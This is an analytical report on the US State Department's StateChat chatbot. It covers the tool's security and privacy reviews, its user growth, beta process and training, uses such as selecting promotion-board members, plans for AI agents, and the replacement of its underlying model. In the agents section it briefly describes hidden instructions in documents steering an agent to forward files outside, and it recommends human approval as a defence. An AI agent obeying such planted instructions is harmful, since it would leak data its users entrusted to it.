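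Waiting also creates a security risk, since staff may turn to public tools in the meantime. Fletcher said at the industry event that even careful employees needed a tool on their own network because "what I don't want is State Department data leaving the State Department environment". Limiting a chatbot to harmless material only partly solves this problem, because a tired officer may still paste a sensitive paragraph into whatever tool is open.

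Agencies can also choose the moderate level, between low and high. Government-wide rules let them keep most controlled unclassified information on moderate systems, and that label covers roughly the same kind of material as the State Department's SBU. The department's embassies handle information that could put people in danger, which may justify the high level. An agency that processes grant applications could probably choose moderate, which has about 80 fewer controls than high, and still let staff use the chatbot for their real work.

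The Pentagon's experience offers a rough comparison on speed. At the end of August 2026, it added an OpenAI product to its list of AI tools for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). "Months" could mean three or eleven, so this is weak evidence that buying a commercial product is quicker than building one. It suggests that an agency shouldn't expect to finish in a few weeks, whether it buys or builds.

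A security approval at any level does not show that a tool's answers are accurate. StateChat could keep a cable secure and still summarize it wrongly. Staff who hear that a tool has the government's strictest unclassified rating might trust it too much, so the training needs to distinguish security from accuracy.

### Privacy and records

The State Department carried out a separate privacy impact assessment for its generative AI platform. Its Foreign Affairs Manual defines such an assessment as an analysis of how an office handles personal information, whether that handling follows the law, and what risks it creates.

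The owner of a conventional system can list in advance the facts it collects, such as passport numbers, but users can type anything into a chatbot. In its privacy assessment of ChatGPT, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) noted that the tool does not actively seek personal information but that users may type in a name, address or phone number. The same is true of StateChat, where a diplomat may also type the name of a foreign contact who would be in trouble if the name leaked.

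Technical controls can limit who sees such a name afterwards, but they can't easily stop somebody from entering it. Preventing that depends on rules and training. The State Department's *Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024), written about a month after StateChat opened to all staff, describes the AI State Hub, an internal site that gives everyone in the department current guidance on safe use. The plan also lists two senior bodies that oversee AI, the Enterprise Governance Board and the AI Steering Committee.

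The rendition of the State Department's playbook mentions the department's assessment but does not describe the findings. Agencies that want a model for such a document can look at the General Services Administration's assessment of USAi, its own AI platform. GSA (2026) published it with the signatures of the system's owner and security manager, which show who is accountable for it.

Records were even harder to handle because the Federal Records Act is decades older than generative AI. The Act requires agencies to keep recorded information that documents their decisions and activities. The department set up its own practices for AI-written text before there was detailed government-wide guidance.

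The National Archives issued that guidance in August 2026, about a month after the playbook. As Graham reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), it covers when agencies should preserve AI-related material and when they need not, and it rejects a "one size fits all" approach. Using a chatbot does not in itself create a record, so agencies don't have to keep every exchange forever, but someone still has to identify the important ones.

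The law's purpose helps with the easier cases. If an officer asks StateChat to shorten a paragraph in a cable, the finished cable is the record, and the request probably has no lasting value. If she asks it to compare three options for an evacuation and then acts on the reply, the exchange may be the best evidence of why she chose one. The alpha version of StateChat would have deleted that conversation the next day, whether or not anyone had saved a copy.

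## How did StateChat grow from 150 testers to 62,000 users?

StateChat grew from about 150 testers in early 2024 to more than 62,000 users in June 2026, or about 78 percent of a staff of roughly 80,000. Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer, had prepared for a faster start. In a September 2025 industry conference talk, released on ACT-IAC's podcast *ICYMI*, she recalled asking before the launch what would happen if 15,000 people logged on the next day. Instead, StateChat gained about 11,000 users in its first quarter of live operation, and Fletcher said it took "a huge amount of education and training" to reach 45,000 to 50,000.

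### The timeline

The table combines the playbook's counts, as Smith reported them, with Fletcher's figure and one from Nextgov/FCW's *State's AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024). Some dates are estimates.

| Date | Stage | Users | Percent of 80,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (estimate) | Alpha test | About 150 | 0.2 |
| August or September 2024 (estimate) | End of beta, launch | 8,000 | 10 |
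| September 2024 | Around the time of launch | 10,000 | 13 |
| October 2024 (estimate) | Start of first live quarter | 12,000 | 15 |
| December 2024 (estimate) | End of first live quarter | 23,000 | 29 |
| September 2025 | About a year after launch | 45,000 to 50,000 | 56 to 63 |
| June 2026 | Count given in the playbook | More than 62,000 | 78 |

None of these accounts gives a launch date, and the clues conflict. According to the StratML rendition, the alpha test came after money from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) arrived in May 2024. Several weeks of alpha testing and five months of beta testing would put the launch in about November. The user survey came a year after the launch, which suggests a date in late August 2024.

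Statements from the time support the earlier date. Blinken (2024), in *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*, a public event on June 28, mentioned time savings that the department had already seen in beta testing. At the same event Matthew Graviss, then the chief data and AI officer, said the team could study tens of thousands of user prompts. The count of 10,000 users in September is stronger evidence. If the beta had run until November and ended with 8,000 users, StateChat could hardly have had 10,000 two months earlier. The September article still refers to alpha testing, which would fit the later date, but it probably means tests of new features, because a tool with 10,000 users would be well past its alpha stage.

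The most likely sequence is therefore an alpha test in early 2024, a beta from about April to August or September, and a launch right after it. If so, the TMF money arrived during the beta and paid to expand a chatbot that people were already testing. Nextgov/FCW also described the effort as about a year and a half old in September 2024, so work must have begun around the spring of 2023. The yearlong security review could also have started in 2023, though this timeline doesn't prove it. An agency starting from scratch when its funding arrives would probably need more than the four months State took to launch.

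The number of beta testers also varies between accounts. Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees* (2025) gives 3,000, and the playbook gives 8,000. Both are probably right, since 3,000 was most likely a stage on the way to 8,000. In PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, Fletcher described a first group of 300 that grew to about 3,000 people, who gave constant feedback before the wider rollout. She may also have been thinking of the keenest testers, since she told the conference that these people used the chatbot all day, every day. The 300 doesn't match the 150 of the alpha test, but it could be the first group the team let into the beta.

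Growth was fastest just after the launch, at about 3,700 new users a month. It then averaged roughly 2,600 to 3,200 a month until September 2025, and 1,300 to 1,900 a month from then until June 2026. Some slowing is normal, because people who have not tried a tool after a year are usually the hardest to persuade.

### How the beta worked

According to the State Department's account, staff who volunteered for the beta had to request access through an automated form and could join once they had logged in with a department credential. The team admitted them in stages and used what it learned from each group to write introductory material for the next. This kept the work manageable for both the team and the users. A few support staff can answer the same question from 300 people, write down the answer, and give it to the next 3,000 before they ask.

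The team was frank about the product's flaws, and its recurring message, according to the rendition, was "StateChat is in beta, and it shows". This was good practice because people who know they are testing a product are more likely to report a fault, such as a lost document, than people who expect a finished one, who may never come back. The team gave the same message to the department's leaders, who might otherwise have taken an early failure as a reason to stop.

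The team reached people where they already got their news, through weekly emails, announcements on the department's internal website and presentations to leaders. It told users which features it was building, which requests it had turned down, and why. Users could get help from written guidance and from the office hours and online community that began during the alpha phase. The playbook recommends designing this support around "personas", or profiles of typical users and their difficulties. For example, a press officer who wants to summarize forty articles before a morning meeting needs different help from a budget analyst who distrusts any number a chatbot produces.

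The team collected feedback through a form inside StateChat, satisfaction surveys, questions at office hours, interviews and direct observation. It also tracked how people used the tool and how often their prompts succeeded. The playbook warns that feedback arrives at once and in large amounts, and can overwhelm a team that has no system for sorting it.

Fletcher told the conference that when the developers changed the underlying prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, early users said whether they liked the result before anyone had announced the change. PYMNTS reported that users often noticed changes before the team's own analytics detected them. Regular users are therefore valuable for catching faults, particularly faults of tone or judgment that are hard to measure automatically.

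But the 8,000 people in the beta, a tenth of the workforce, were volunteers who wanted a chatbot enough to fill in a form. Their enthusiasm was good evidence that StateChat helped people who were looking for such a tool, but it was almost no evidence of how many others would use it. This may be why Fletcher, by her own account, "wildly underestimated" the training and conversation that other employees would need. Another agency could avoid the same surprise by inviting a few hundred randomly chosen employees into the beta and seeing how many log in a second time.

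### Thunderdome

To decide which requests to act on, the team developed an exercise called Thunderdome, a name that recalls the fighting arena in the *Mad Max* films. The rendition describes five steps:

1. The team gathers comments from many sources, so that the loudest users do not set the agenda.
2. It reviews the comments, looks for themes and draws up possible features and improvements.
3. In a prioritization session, participants weigh each idea's technical feasibility, fit with the organization's aims and likely effect.
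4. Users vote on the shortened list.
5. The team publishes a broad plan of what it will build, usually covering six months.

The first Thunderdome drew on six feedback channels, about 800 survey respondents and 22 interviews with "power users", people who used StateChat heavily and knew it well. It produced a six-month plan built around the ten features users had asked for most.

Because the feasibility review comes before the vote, users never choose something the team can't build, and the team never has to overrule a popular decision. But developers also decide which ideas users can vote on, so users won't see a difficult but valuable idea if developers drop it at the third step. Publishing the rejected ideas with a reason for each would limit this problem, and the rendition suggests the team explained at least some of its refusals.

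Eight hundred respondents would be a tenth of the users if the survey took place at the end of the beta, and a larger share if it took place earlier. That is a respectable response for a voluntary survey. However, both the survey and the interviews favored people who were already committed. A power user may ask for a way to compare five documents at once when a clearer button would help a newcomer more. Someone who tried StateChat once, got a bad answer and left probably did not fill in the survey, although that person could have told the team the most about why the other nine-tenths of the department might stay away.

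An agency that copies Thunderdome should set aside time for required work first, without putting it to a vote, and let users compete over the remaining time. Few users would rank better screen reader support among their top ten requests, because few need it, but federal law requires the department to provide it. The same is true of most security repairs.

Its greatest benefit may have been letting people see the result. Employees who fill in a survey and hear nothing back tend to skip the next one. The published plan let StateChat's users check whether their requests had made the list and, six months later, whether the features had arrived. The account doesn't list the ten features or give the number delivered on time, so the first round is better evidence that the team had a sound way to choose features than that it delivered them as promised.

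### When to stop testing

Nextgov reported that the playbook advises agencies to define exactly when beta testing ends. Without such a decision a tool can stay in beta for years, with users unsure whether to rely on it and managers reluctant to pay for proper support. According to the rendition, the department prepared to open StateChat to everyone when it had met these conditions:

- The core functions worked reliably under heavy use.
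- The team had fixed all critical defects.
- Users gave consistently positive feedback and kept using the tool.
- The support system could handle many more people.
- The organization was sufficiently behind the launch.

Security was also a condition, no matter how favorable the user reviews were. The department required mission-critical functions to be nearly perfect but let less risky ones launch with known flaws if that meant learning sooner. For example, an agency might tolerate a clumsy export button but not a login system that sometimes shows one person's conversations to another.

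The list is sensible, but it has no numbers, and most of its items are open to interpretation. A team eager to launch can always find that feedback is "consistently positive". Agencies would do better to write down their thresholds before the beta starts. They might require that the system stay up with 15,000 people logged in, that half of new users return within a month, and that the support desk answer most questions within a day. The first would have addressed Fletcher's worry about a rush on the first day, and the second would have revealed the problem she actually had, which was that too few new users came back.

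### Launch and training

The playbook recommends launching in phases, with the support of the agency's leaders. Fletcher's recollection suggests that the department itself opened StateChat to all 80,000 people at about the same time, so the phases may have applied more to publicity and training than to access. Only about 4,000 new users joined each month, so a slower opening would have made little difference to the load.

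Leaders had been promoting AI for some time. At the June 2024 event, Blinken summed up his advice to staff as "Just get started" and announced AI.State, an internal site with training videos, a prompt library and examples of use. The heads of cybersecurity, technology and AI met every couple of weeks. Graviss told Nextgov/FCW that "leadership attention can really drive adoption". His example was senior officials clearing obstacles together, which is better evidence that leaders speed up a project than that they change how employees work.

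Their backing did help show staff that they were allowed to use the tool. Gharun Lacy, who led cybersecurity at the Diplomatic Security Service, said his own directorate was among StateChat's main adopters. It is hard for a manager to forbid a chatbot on security grounds when the security office uses it every day. Even so, about a year after the launch, with StateChat's logo on the staff homepage, an employee asked Fletcher whether using it was permitted. Fletcher had thought the answer was obvious, since her bureau had built the tool for staff to use. Explicit permission from the head of each bureau might help such employees more than another speech by the secretary.

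StateChat also kept growing after the people who started it left. Blinken left in January 2025 with the change of administration, and Graviss left in February. StateChat probably had between 23,000 and 30,000 users then, and the number has more than doubled since. This is somewhat reassuring for agencies, because few technology projects keep the same political leaders from start to finish.

One theme of the training was to "meet users where they are", according to the playbook as quoted by Nextgov. The team tailored its material to people's skills, daily work and circumstances. This was especially important because most of the department's staff work abroad and embassies depend heavily on local employees. Many of the 62,000 users are probably local staff, and some write to the chatbot in their second or third language.

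Some of the best material came from users. Graviss said the team could study the prompts of the most skilled users and turn them into lessons for everyone else. This is efficient because a prompt that worked for one consular officer will probably work for another. It also means other people may read what staff type. Nextgov/FCW reported that the consulting firm Deloitte was helping to analyze prompts and replies. An agency that does the same should tell its employees clearly, because it's fair to do so and because those who find out by accident may stop using the tool.

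According to Nextgov/FCW, the department had trained roughly 55,000 people by October 2026, fewer than StateChat's 62,000 users four months earlier. At least 7,000 people had therefore used it without this training, and more if some of those trained never tried it. The 55,000 also includes both people who took a full course and people who may have attended only a short webinar.

It is difficult to tell how much of the growth came from training. Training and use rose together, which is consistent with training bringing people in. But over the same two years, chatbots became familiar outside work, the underlying models improved, and the team added features that users had requested. Fletcher, who watched the growth happen, is convinced that training was essential. An agency that wanted firmer evidence could train some bureaus a few months before others and compare how many people in each group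 start using the tool.

The playbook allows six to eight months for driving adoption, which looks short given the department's own experience. If users joined at a steady rate between the known counts, StateChat reached half the workforce in about June 2025, ten months after launch, and took roughly another year to reach 78 percent. Agencies should therefore plan to pay trainers for two years.

### What counts as a user

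The Technology Modernization Fund says that StateChat has reached 62,000 employees "at 98% adoption across global posts". The 98 percent is the share of posts that have adopted StateChat, not the share of employees who use it. MeriTalk reports the figure as 98 percent of US diplomatic posts, meaning embassies, consulates and similar offices abroad, which is about 265 of roughly 270.

Neither account defines adoption by a post. If one user is enough, the figure is a poor measure of how many people use the tool. If a post has 40 employees and each has only a 10 percent chance of being a user, the chance that it has at least one user is still above 98 percent. Graviss made a similar observation at Blinken's event in 2024. He said that every post has somebody who can play the guitar, and likewise somebody willing to try AI. He thought the hard part was spreading that person's knowledge to colleagues.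 The 98 percent does show that StateChat works almost everywhere the department operates, including places with slow internet, which is a real achievement for a worldwide organization.

The 78 percent figure is a better measure of reach, but it assumes a staff of 80,000. Fletcher told the conference that about 100,000 people use the department's systems, and PYMNTS gave the same number for the department's employees. The larger total may include contractors and others with accounts. If all of them can use StateChat, its share falls to 62 percent. The 80,000 figure may also be out of date, since Graviss was already using it in 2024 and the department cut jobs in 2025.

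A larger uncertainty is whether the 62,000 are current users or everyone who has ever used StateChat. Press accounts of Fletcher's talk differ on this point. Defense One wrote that 45,000 to 50,000 workers were using the chatbot, while Global Government Forum's *US state department looking to agentic AI to ‘take action’ for officials* (2025) reported that this many had used it since its introduction. Fletcher's own words fit either version. A running total can only rise, because it would still include someone who asked StateChat one question in 2024 or who has since left the department.

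None of these accounts gives the number of daily, weekly or monthly users, but the TMF's estimates of time saved allow a rough guess. The fund reports that users save an average of two hours a week each and a total of 20,000 hours a week across the most common uses, which would correspond to about 10,000 people. Its projection of nearly 2 million hours for 2026 would correspond to about 19,000. The fund may have calculated these totals differently, and people can use a chatbot every week without saving time. Still, the estimates are consistent with most of the department having tried StateChat and perhaps a quarter relying on it.

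The department could probably settle the matter, since the StateChat team tracked usage and sustained engagement during the beta. The most useful numbers for other agencies would be how many people sent at least one prompt in a given week and how many new users were still using the tool after three months.

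## What do staff use StateChat for, and what are AI agents meant to add?

Staff use StateChat mainly to read and write faster. It helps them draft emails and reports, translate documents, summarize cables and look up the department's rules. In 2025 the department also said it would use the chatbot to help pick the panels that decide diplomats' promotions, which is the most disputed use so far. The department now wants AI agents that can carry out tasks for staff, such as filing a form.

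### Drafting, translating and summarizing

Reuters reporters Satter and Pamuk wrote in June 2025 that staff were using StateChat to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyze cables. An officer who returns from meeting a foreign minister with six pages of rough notes can ask StateChat to put them in order and draft a cable, then correct the draft from memory. This saves her the typing and some of the organizing. But the cable's most useful sentence may be about what the minister avoided mentioning, and only someone who was at the meeting can supply that.

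Even a rough translation is useful. Suppose a consular officer receives a ten-page police report in Portuguese about an American who has just been jailed. With a quick English version, he can see whether the case is urgent and which page matters. If his next step depends on one phrase on that page, he can ask a local colleague to check it in the original, which takes her much less time than translating all ten pages.

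The argument for summaries is the amount of material to read. One person spending two minutes on each cable would need 210 hours to read an average day's 6,300. The Technology Modernization Fund also lists countless media summaries and structured reports among the department's products. A desk officer back from two weeks' leave might ask for the main developments in one embassy's cables about a border dispute, then open the three cables that look important.

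Mistakes can build up when people use the same tool to draft cables and to summarize them. If a draft keeps 95 percent of the important points from a meeting, and a summary of the finished cable keeps 95 percent of those, the reader in Washington gets about 90 percent. The missing points may also be the unusual ones, which are often the reason for writing a cable. Readers should be able to open the original cable from the summary with one click.

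Staff have separate tools for some of this work, such as Northstar for media coverage and the SMART toolset for official correspondence. A press officer can use StateChat to translate one article into English, but a media analysis tool should be better for tracking how coverage of a trade dispute changed across forty newspapers over a month.

### Finding a rule in the Foreign Affairs Manual

The Foreign Affairs Manual and its handbooks contain the department's internal rules, on subjects from computer security to promotions. A program called FAMsearch answers questions from their text. Tools of this kind usually search the documents for passages that match the question, then give those passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Without the search step, the model would rely on what it learned in training, which could include rules the department has since changed.

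Suppose an officer asks whether someone who sat on a promotion panel last year may sit on one this year. The State Department's *Promotion of Members of the Foreign Service* (2025), a chapter of the manual, bars panel members from serving two years in a row, so the answer is no. Members also "ideally" should not serve more than once every three years, so someone who served two years ago may serve again, but preferably should not. A summary that left out "ideally" would wrongly rule that person out.

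Under the same chapter, each year's panels follow published instructions called precepts, which override the manual where the two differ. A tool that searched only the manual and handbooks could quote the right paragraph accurately and still give the officer the wrong rule. Answers should therefore include the section number and date, and staff should know which documents the tool does not search.

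FAMsearch used to have its own tab. According to Smith, it now runs in the background of StateChat, so staff can ask about a rule in the same box they use for everything else. The change fits the playbook's advice, reported by Nextgov, to build several functions into a single interface, and it probably most helps people who never knew the tab was there. But users of the tab knew their answers would come from the manual. Now StateChat has to detect that a question is about a rule, and if it fails to, the user may get a confident-sounding answer from the model's general knowledge. Showing the source with every answer would let users see whether it came from the manual.

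### The promotion panels

Each year, panels called Foreign Service Selection Boards review diplomats' files and rank each diplomat against others in the same class. The boards recommend people for promotion, and they can recommend withholding a pay increase or identify officers the department should consider removing.

The 2025 boards were due to begin on May 27. Two weeks earlier, the department postponed them indefinitely and told its chosen members that they were no longer needed. The American Foreign Service Association (2025), the diplomats' professional association and union, objected that the department was violating its own rules and asked who would now make up the boards.

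Satter and Pamuk's *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (Reuters, 2025) describes a June 9 cable under which StateChat would pick the foreign service officers who sit on the boards. The cable's stated aim was to "perform unbiased selection" based on employees' skill codes, which identify their specialties, and their grades, or ranks. The department would then screen the list for disciplinary and security problems, among other things. A spokesperson told Reuters that the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI".

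Under this plan, StateChat would help decide who reads the files, but people would still read them and rank the candidates. A mistake in picking members is easier to fix than a mistake in judging a candidate, because officials can check the list of names before the board meets. The choice of members can still influence the results. A board made up mostly of former political officers might value a record of negotiation more than one with several people who have run large consular sections.

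Whether the selection was unbiased depends on how StateChat made it, and the Reuters account is consistent with two methods. StateChat may have helped someone write an ordinary database query to filter personnel by skill code and grade, and a few lines of code to draw names at random from the result. That method could be sound, and anyone could check the code and run it again. Alternatively, someone may have given the chatbot a list of names and asked it to choose. That method would be poor, because language models are bad at choosing at random and can favor some names over others for no visible reason.

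Even a perfectly random draw would not ensure that every board meets the legal requirements. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of state to assure that each board includes "a substantial number of women and members of minority groups". If 40 percent of the eligible officers were women and software drew six names at random, about 23 percent of the boards would have one woman or none. Someone therefore has to check each board after the draw and correct its composition where necessary. According to Satter and Pamuk, the cable did not mention female or minority representation. The union did not comment directly on the use of AI, but it asked how the department intended to meet this obligation.

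Grades and skill codes also cover only some of the manual's requirements for board members. Members from the department should, as far as possible, rank at least one class above the people they review, which a database can show. They should also have a superior record and "a reputation for unbiased judgment", which aren't recorded in a grade or skill code. The boards also need members of the public, who have neither. The director general of the Foreign Service has to approve every member, so StateChat could only propose names.

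The older method also had problems. In *Foreign Service Promotions* (2024), GAO, Congress's auditor, found that historically disadvantaged ethnic groups and people with disabilities were underrepresented on the boards, and that the department kept incomplete records of how it applied its requirements for members. The department agreed to consider how the boards could better reflect the Foreign Service as a whole. Software could help with the record-keeping, since the department could save the query, the list and the reason for every later change. But it would not correct the underrepresentation unless someone instructed it to consider representation.

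The 2025 promotion lists were out by August 26, eleven weeks after the cable, so the boards must have met over the summer. The American Foreign Service Association's *Statement on the 2025 Foreign Service Promotion Lists* (2025) criticized the department because at least 10 of the 264 Foreign Service employees it had laid off in July were on the lists. The statement does not mention AI, perhaps because the selection of board members went smoothly, or only because the layoffs mattered more to the union. The department has not published the method it finally used or the make-up of the boards.

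The dispute may return if the union regains its formal recognition, which it was seeking in court by spring 2026. The manual requires the department to send the names of proposed board members to the employees' bargaining representative, "if any", for comment. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2026) expected that a court victory would also let the union force negotiations over the composition of the boards. Those talks would probably cover how StateChat proposes names.

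Neither the StratML rendition of the playbook's first three phases nor the articles on the playbook by Nextgov, MeriTalk and Smith mention the selection boards. If the later chapters also leave the case out, other agencies will miss a useful lesson. Staff who are happy to let a chatbot shorten their emails may feel differently when it has a part in their promotions, and an agency should explain its method to them before they read about it in the news.

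### From one chatbot to several agents

The playbook names agent orchestration as the department's next direction. Slides from WestEd (2026), an education research organization, explain that an agent, unlike a chatbot, has an "orchestrator" that plans a task, uses outside tools and puts the steps in order. MeriTalk reported that the department wants to coordinate several specialized agents on one complex task. To prepare for an official visit, for example, one agent might search recent cables, another check the travel rules, and a third draft the schedule. The orchestrator would assign the work and combine the results.

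Splitting the work has a security advantage because each agent needs access only to the systems for its own part. The agent that reads cables, for example, doesn't need to be able to book a hotel. But each agent can also build on the previous one's mistakes. If the first agent finds an old cable with the wrong date for the visit, the others may schedule everything for the wrong week.

Fletcher, the chief information officer, has a more ordinary example. StateChat could already answer questions, but in September 2025 she said she also wanted it to "put in my leave slip, which is in a different system", according to Global Government Forum. Suppose an employee types that she wants next Friday off. An orchestrated system could handle the request like this:

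1. The orchestrator recognizes a leave request and passes it to an agent that deals with personnel matters.
2. That agent confirms who is asking and reads her leave balance.
3. Another agent checks the leave rules, much as FAMsearch does now.
4. The personnel agent fills in the form in the leave system and shows her the date and the number of hours.
5. She confirms, and the agent submits the form.
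6. Her supervisor approves or refuses the request, as before.

A chatbot could do the second and third steps because they only involve reading. The fourth and fifth steps change something in another system, so a mistake there has consequences even if nobody believes what the chatbot wrote. "Next Friday" could mean either of two dates, and it may not be a working day at embassies where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday. If each of the first five steps goes right 98 percent of the time, about one request in ten will contain a mistake.

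### Permissions, checks and records

To file the form, the agent needs permission to both read and write in the leave system. Ideally it would use the employee's own permissions for a few minutes. The WestEd slides describe agents that receive temporary credentials for outside services, and programming connections that define which actions an agent may take. With both limits, the agent could submit a leave request for this employee and do nothing else. An agent with a permanent account that can edit everyone's leave would be easier to build, but a single fault or successful attack could then affect the whole department.

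Instructions hidden in documents are the most worrying attack because they can affect what an agent does as well as what it says, for instance by making it forward a file to an outside address. An agent that reads untrusted documents should therefore need a person's approval to send messages.

The simplest check on a leave request is to have the employee confirm it, which takes a few seconds. The system should also look for an existing request before it submits a new one, because an agent that gets no reply on a slow embassy connection might try again and book the same day twice.

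Human checks take a lot of staff time when an agent handles thousands of cases and nobody is already at a keyboard to confirm each one. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considered such checks unsustainable after staff reductions there. The State Department has cut jobs too, but a shortage of reviewers is a reason to choose carefully what people review, or to give an agent less to do. A wrong leave request is easy to cancel, so the employee's confirmation is enough. A payment to a foreign contractor or a change to a visa file is much harder to undo, so a second person should check it, even if that removes most of the time saved.

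Agents also require better records than chatbots do. If an employee's balance is eight hours short in December, the saved conversation shows only what she asked for. Finding the error would require a log of what the agent read, what it submitted, whose authority it used and who confirmed the submission. Under the National Archives guidance that Graham reported, agencies decide which AI material they must preserve, so the department should settle how long to keep these logs before a dispute arises.

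The articles on the playbook report its plans for agents but no safeguards specific to them. But the State Department held StateChat's critical functions to a stricter launch standard than its less risky ones. Applying the same approach to agents would allow experiments with leave slips early on and with payments much later. Agencies that want guidance specific to agents could look at the Urban Institute's playbook for state and local governments, which Levinson (2026) covered in September in *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*.

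### Is a leave slip worth an agent?

Filing leave requests probably doesn't justify an AI agent on its own. If an employee files ten requests a year and the agent saves her three minutes on each, she gains half an hour a year. NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from the association of state governments' chief information officers, repeats much larger estimates for agents, including time savings of 30 to 60 percent. Those estimates come from a book about how agents will reinvent business and are a poor basis for a budget. Leave requests are better seen as a safe first test of the identity checks, permissions and logs that more valuable tasks would need.

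A simpler way to handle leave requests would be for programmers to connect the leave system to the balance and put a button on the staff homepage, without a language model. That would be cheaper to run and would never misread a date like "next Friday". Agents make more sense when staff have to use dozens of old systems and there isn't enough money to connect them all. Fletcher has made roughly this argument. MeriTalk reported that she wanted to "aggressively deploy" agents to improve employees' experience while buying time for broader modernization of the department's technology. In FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*, she paired agents with plans to consolidate and simplify the agency.

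Using agents to put off replacing old systems is reasonable as long as the department uses the time to work on replacements. An agent that hides a bad system from staff also removes their reason to complain about it, but the system still needs maintenance and security repairs. When the department replaces the system, it will also have to rebuild the agent's connection.

### What was running by late 2026

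In September 2025, Fletcher said the department was "building to" the leave-slip agent. In April 2026, Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was in the "exploration stage" with agents and was concentrating on guardrails and on reducing administrative work, according to FedScoop. The playbook, published that July, still presented orchestration as a future step.

At least one experiment went beyond office forms. Vocolife's *State Dept. Tests Agentic AI*, a summary of a FedScoop report, describes an agent that sorted through the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, which would take a person four days. If those are eight-hour days, the agent was about 77 times as fast. The agent ran in a test environment and staff checked its findings, so the time saved depends on how long the checking took. Malware analysis is a sensible place to start because the agent can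 work on an isolated machine, where a mistake does little harm, and an expert can verify the result.

Will (2026) reported in *New TMF investments* on October 2 that the State, Agriculture and Transportation departments would share four new Technology Modernization Fund investments worth $83 million, for uses including AI agents and faster environmental reviews. The State Department does fewer environmental reviews than the other two, so its share is more likely to be for AI. Later that month, Erik Peterson, StateChat's product owner, took part in the Nextgov/FCW webcast *Advancing AI from Answers to Actions*. By then, the department had not announced a general release of an agent that files leave requests or does similar work for staff.

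## What happened when the model behind StateChat was replaced?

In early March 2026, the State Department replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the language model behind StateChat, because President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. StateChat kept its access to the department's documents, but its information about the outside world now ended 13 months earlier than before.

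### The parts of StateChat

StateChat uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). The department's staff built the interface and the connections to its cables and files, supported by Palantir's Foundry platform. The department can change the language model without rebuilding the rest because, in most chatbots of this kind, the software sends the model everything it needs with each question, including the standing instructions and any relevant document passages.

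The department may have bought at least some of its access to Claude through another company rather than directly from Anthropic. An internal message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). "Sub" presumably means subcontractor. An agency in that position needs to ask its main contractor which models it is using, since the contract's title may not name them.

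### From the directive to the deadline

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, unrelated to StateChat, led to the switch. According to the court, the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that this would give a private company a veto over military operations. The Pentagon later added that it could not trust Anthropic not to alter its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

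On February 27, Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. His post also mentioned a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. It is unclear whether the State Department could have used those six months, though The Decoder interpreted the order as giving them to all agencies.

The State Department replaced Claude in StateChat without waiting to find out. By the following Tuesday, Reuters had seen a memo announcing that StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now", with more information to come, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). In an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the department confirmed the change and asked staff with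 custom assistants running on Claude to move them to another approved model by March 6, which gave them at most five working days.

A department spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that Claude was no longer available on the enterprise AI platform. The order therefore also affected any project besides StateChat that used Claude on the platform. For example, a programmer who had built a crisis tool with Claude would have had to change it.

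### A reserve model from 2025

The speed of the switch suggests that GPT-4.1 was already inside the department's secured system. The original security approval had taken about a year, and even a much shorter review would not have fit into a weekend and two working days. The quick switch is the best evidence that the shared platform worked as its designers intended, since StateChat could lose its model without shutting down for months.

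But the department had to use what it had ready. The Decoder called GPT-4.1 outdated, and OpenAI had released it in April 2025, about five months before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. To have a good replacement in an emergency, an agency has to keep approving newer models before it needs them, which takes reviewers' time and is easy to postpone.

The older model's main drawback was that its knowledge was less current. According to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026), the older model's training data ended in May 2024, while the Claude version had data from as late as June 2025. The May date comes from the internal document, but the June date is less certain because it comes from an anonymous source. If both are right, StateChat's general knowledge went from about nine months out of date to about 22.

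Those 13 months included changes that matter to diplomats. A model that has no information from after May 2024 would name Antony Blinken as secretary of state and Bashar al-Assad as president of Syria, unless something in the conversation corrected it. The error about Blinken is harmless because every employee would notice it, but a mistake about a deputy minister in a small country could get into a briefing paper.

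The problem was smaller for work that started from a document. If an officer uploaded yesterday's cable about Syria and asked for a summary, GPT-4.1 could get the current president's name from the cable. The developers could also have added a few facts, such as the date and the names of senior officials, to StateChat's standing instructions, but adding a year of world news would have been impractical. Staff most needed a warning to check any answer about recent events that did not cite a document.

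### What else changes with the model

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the people who had come to rely on the old one would take much longer. Most of the work falls to users, who have to find out what the new model does differently.

Developers write a chatbot's standing instructions by trial and error, adding a line whenever the model does something they dislike. The instructions therefore suit the model they tested. "Be brief" might get a good half-page summary from one model and two useless sentences from another, so the developers have to go through the list again when the model is replaced.

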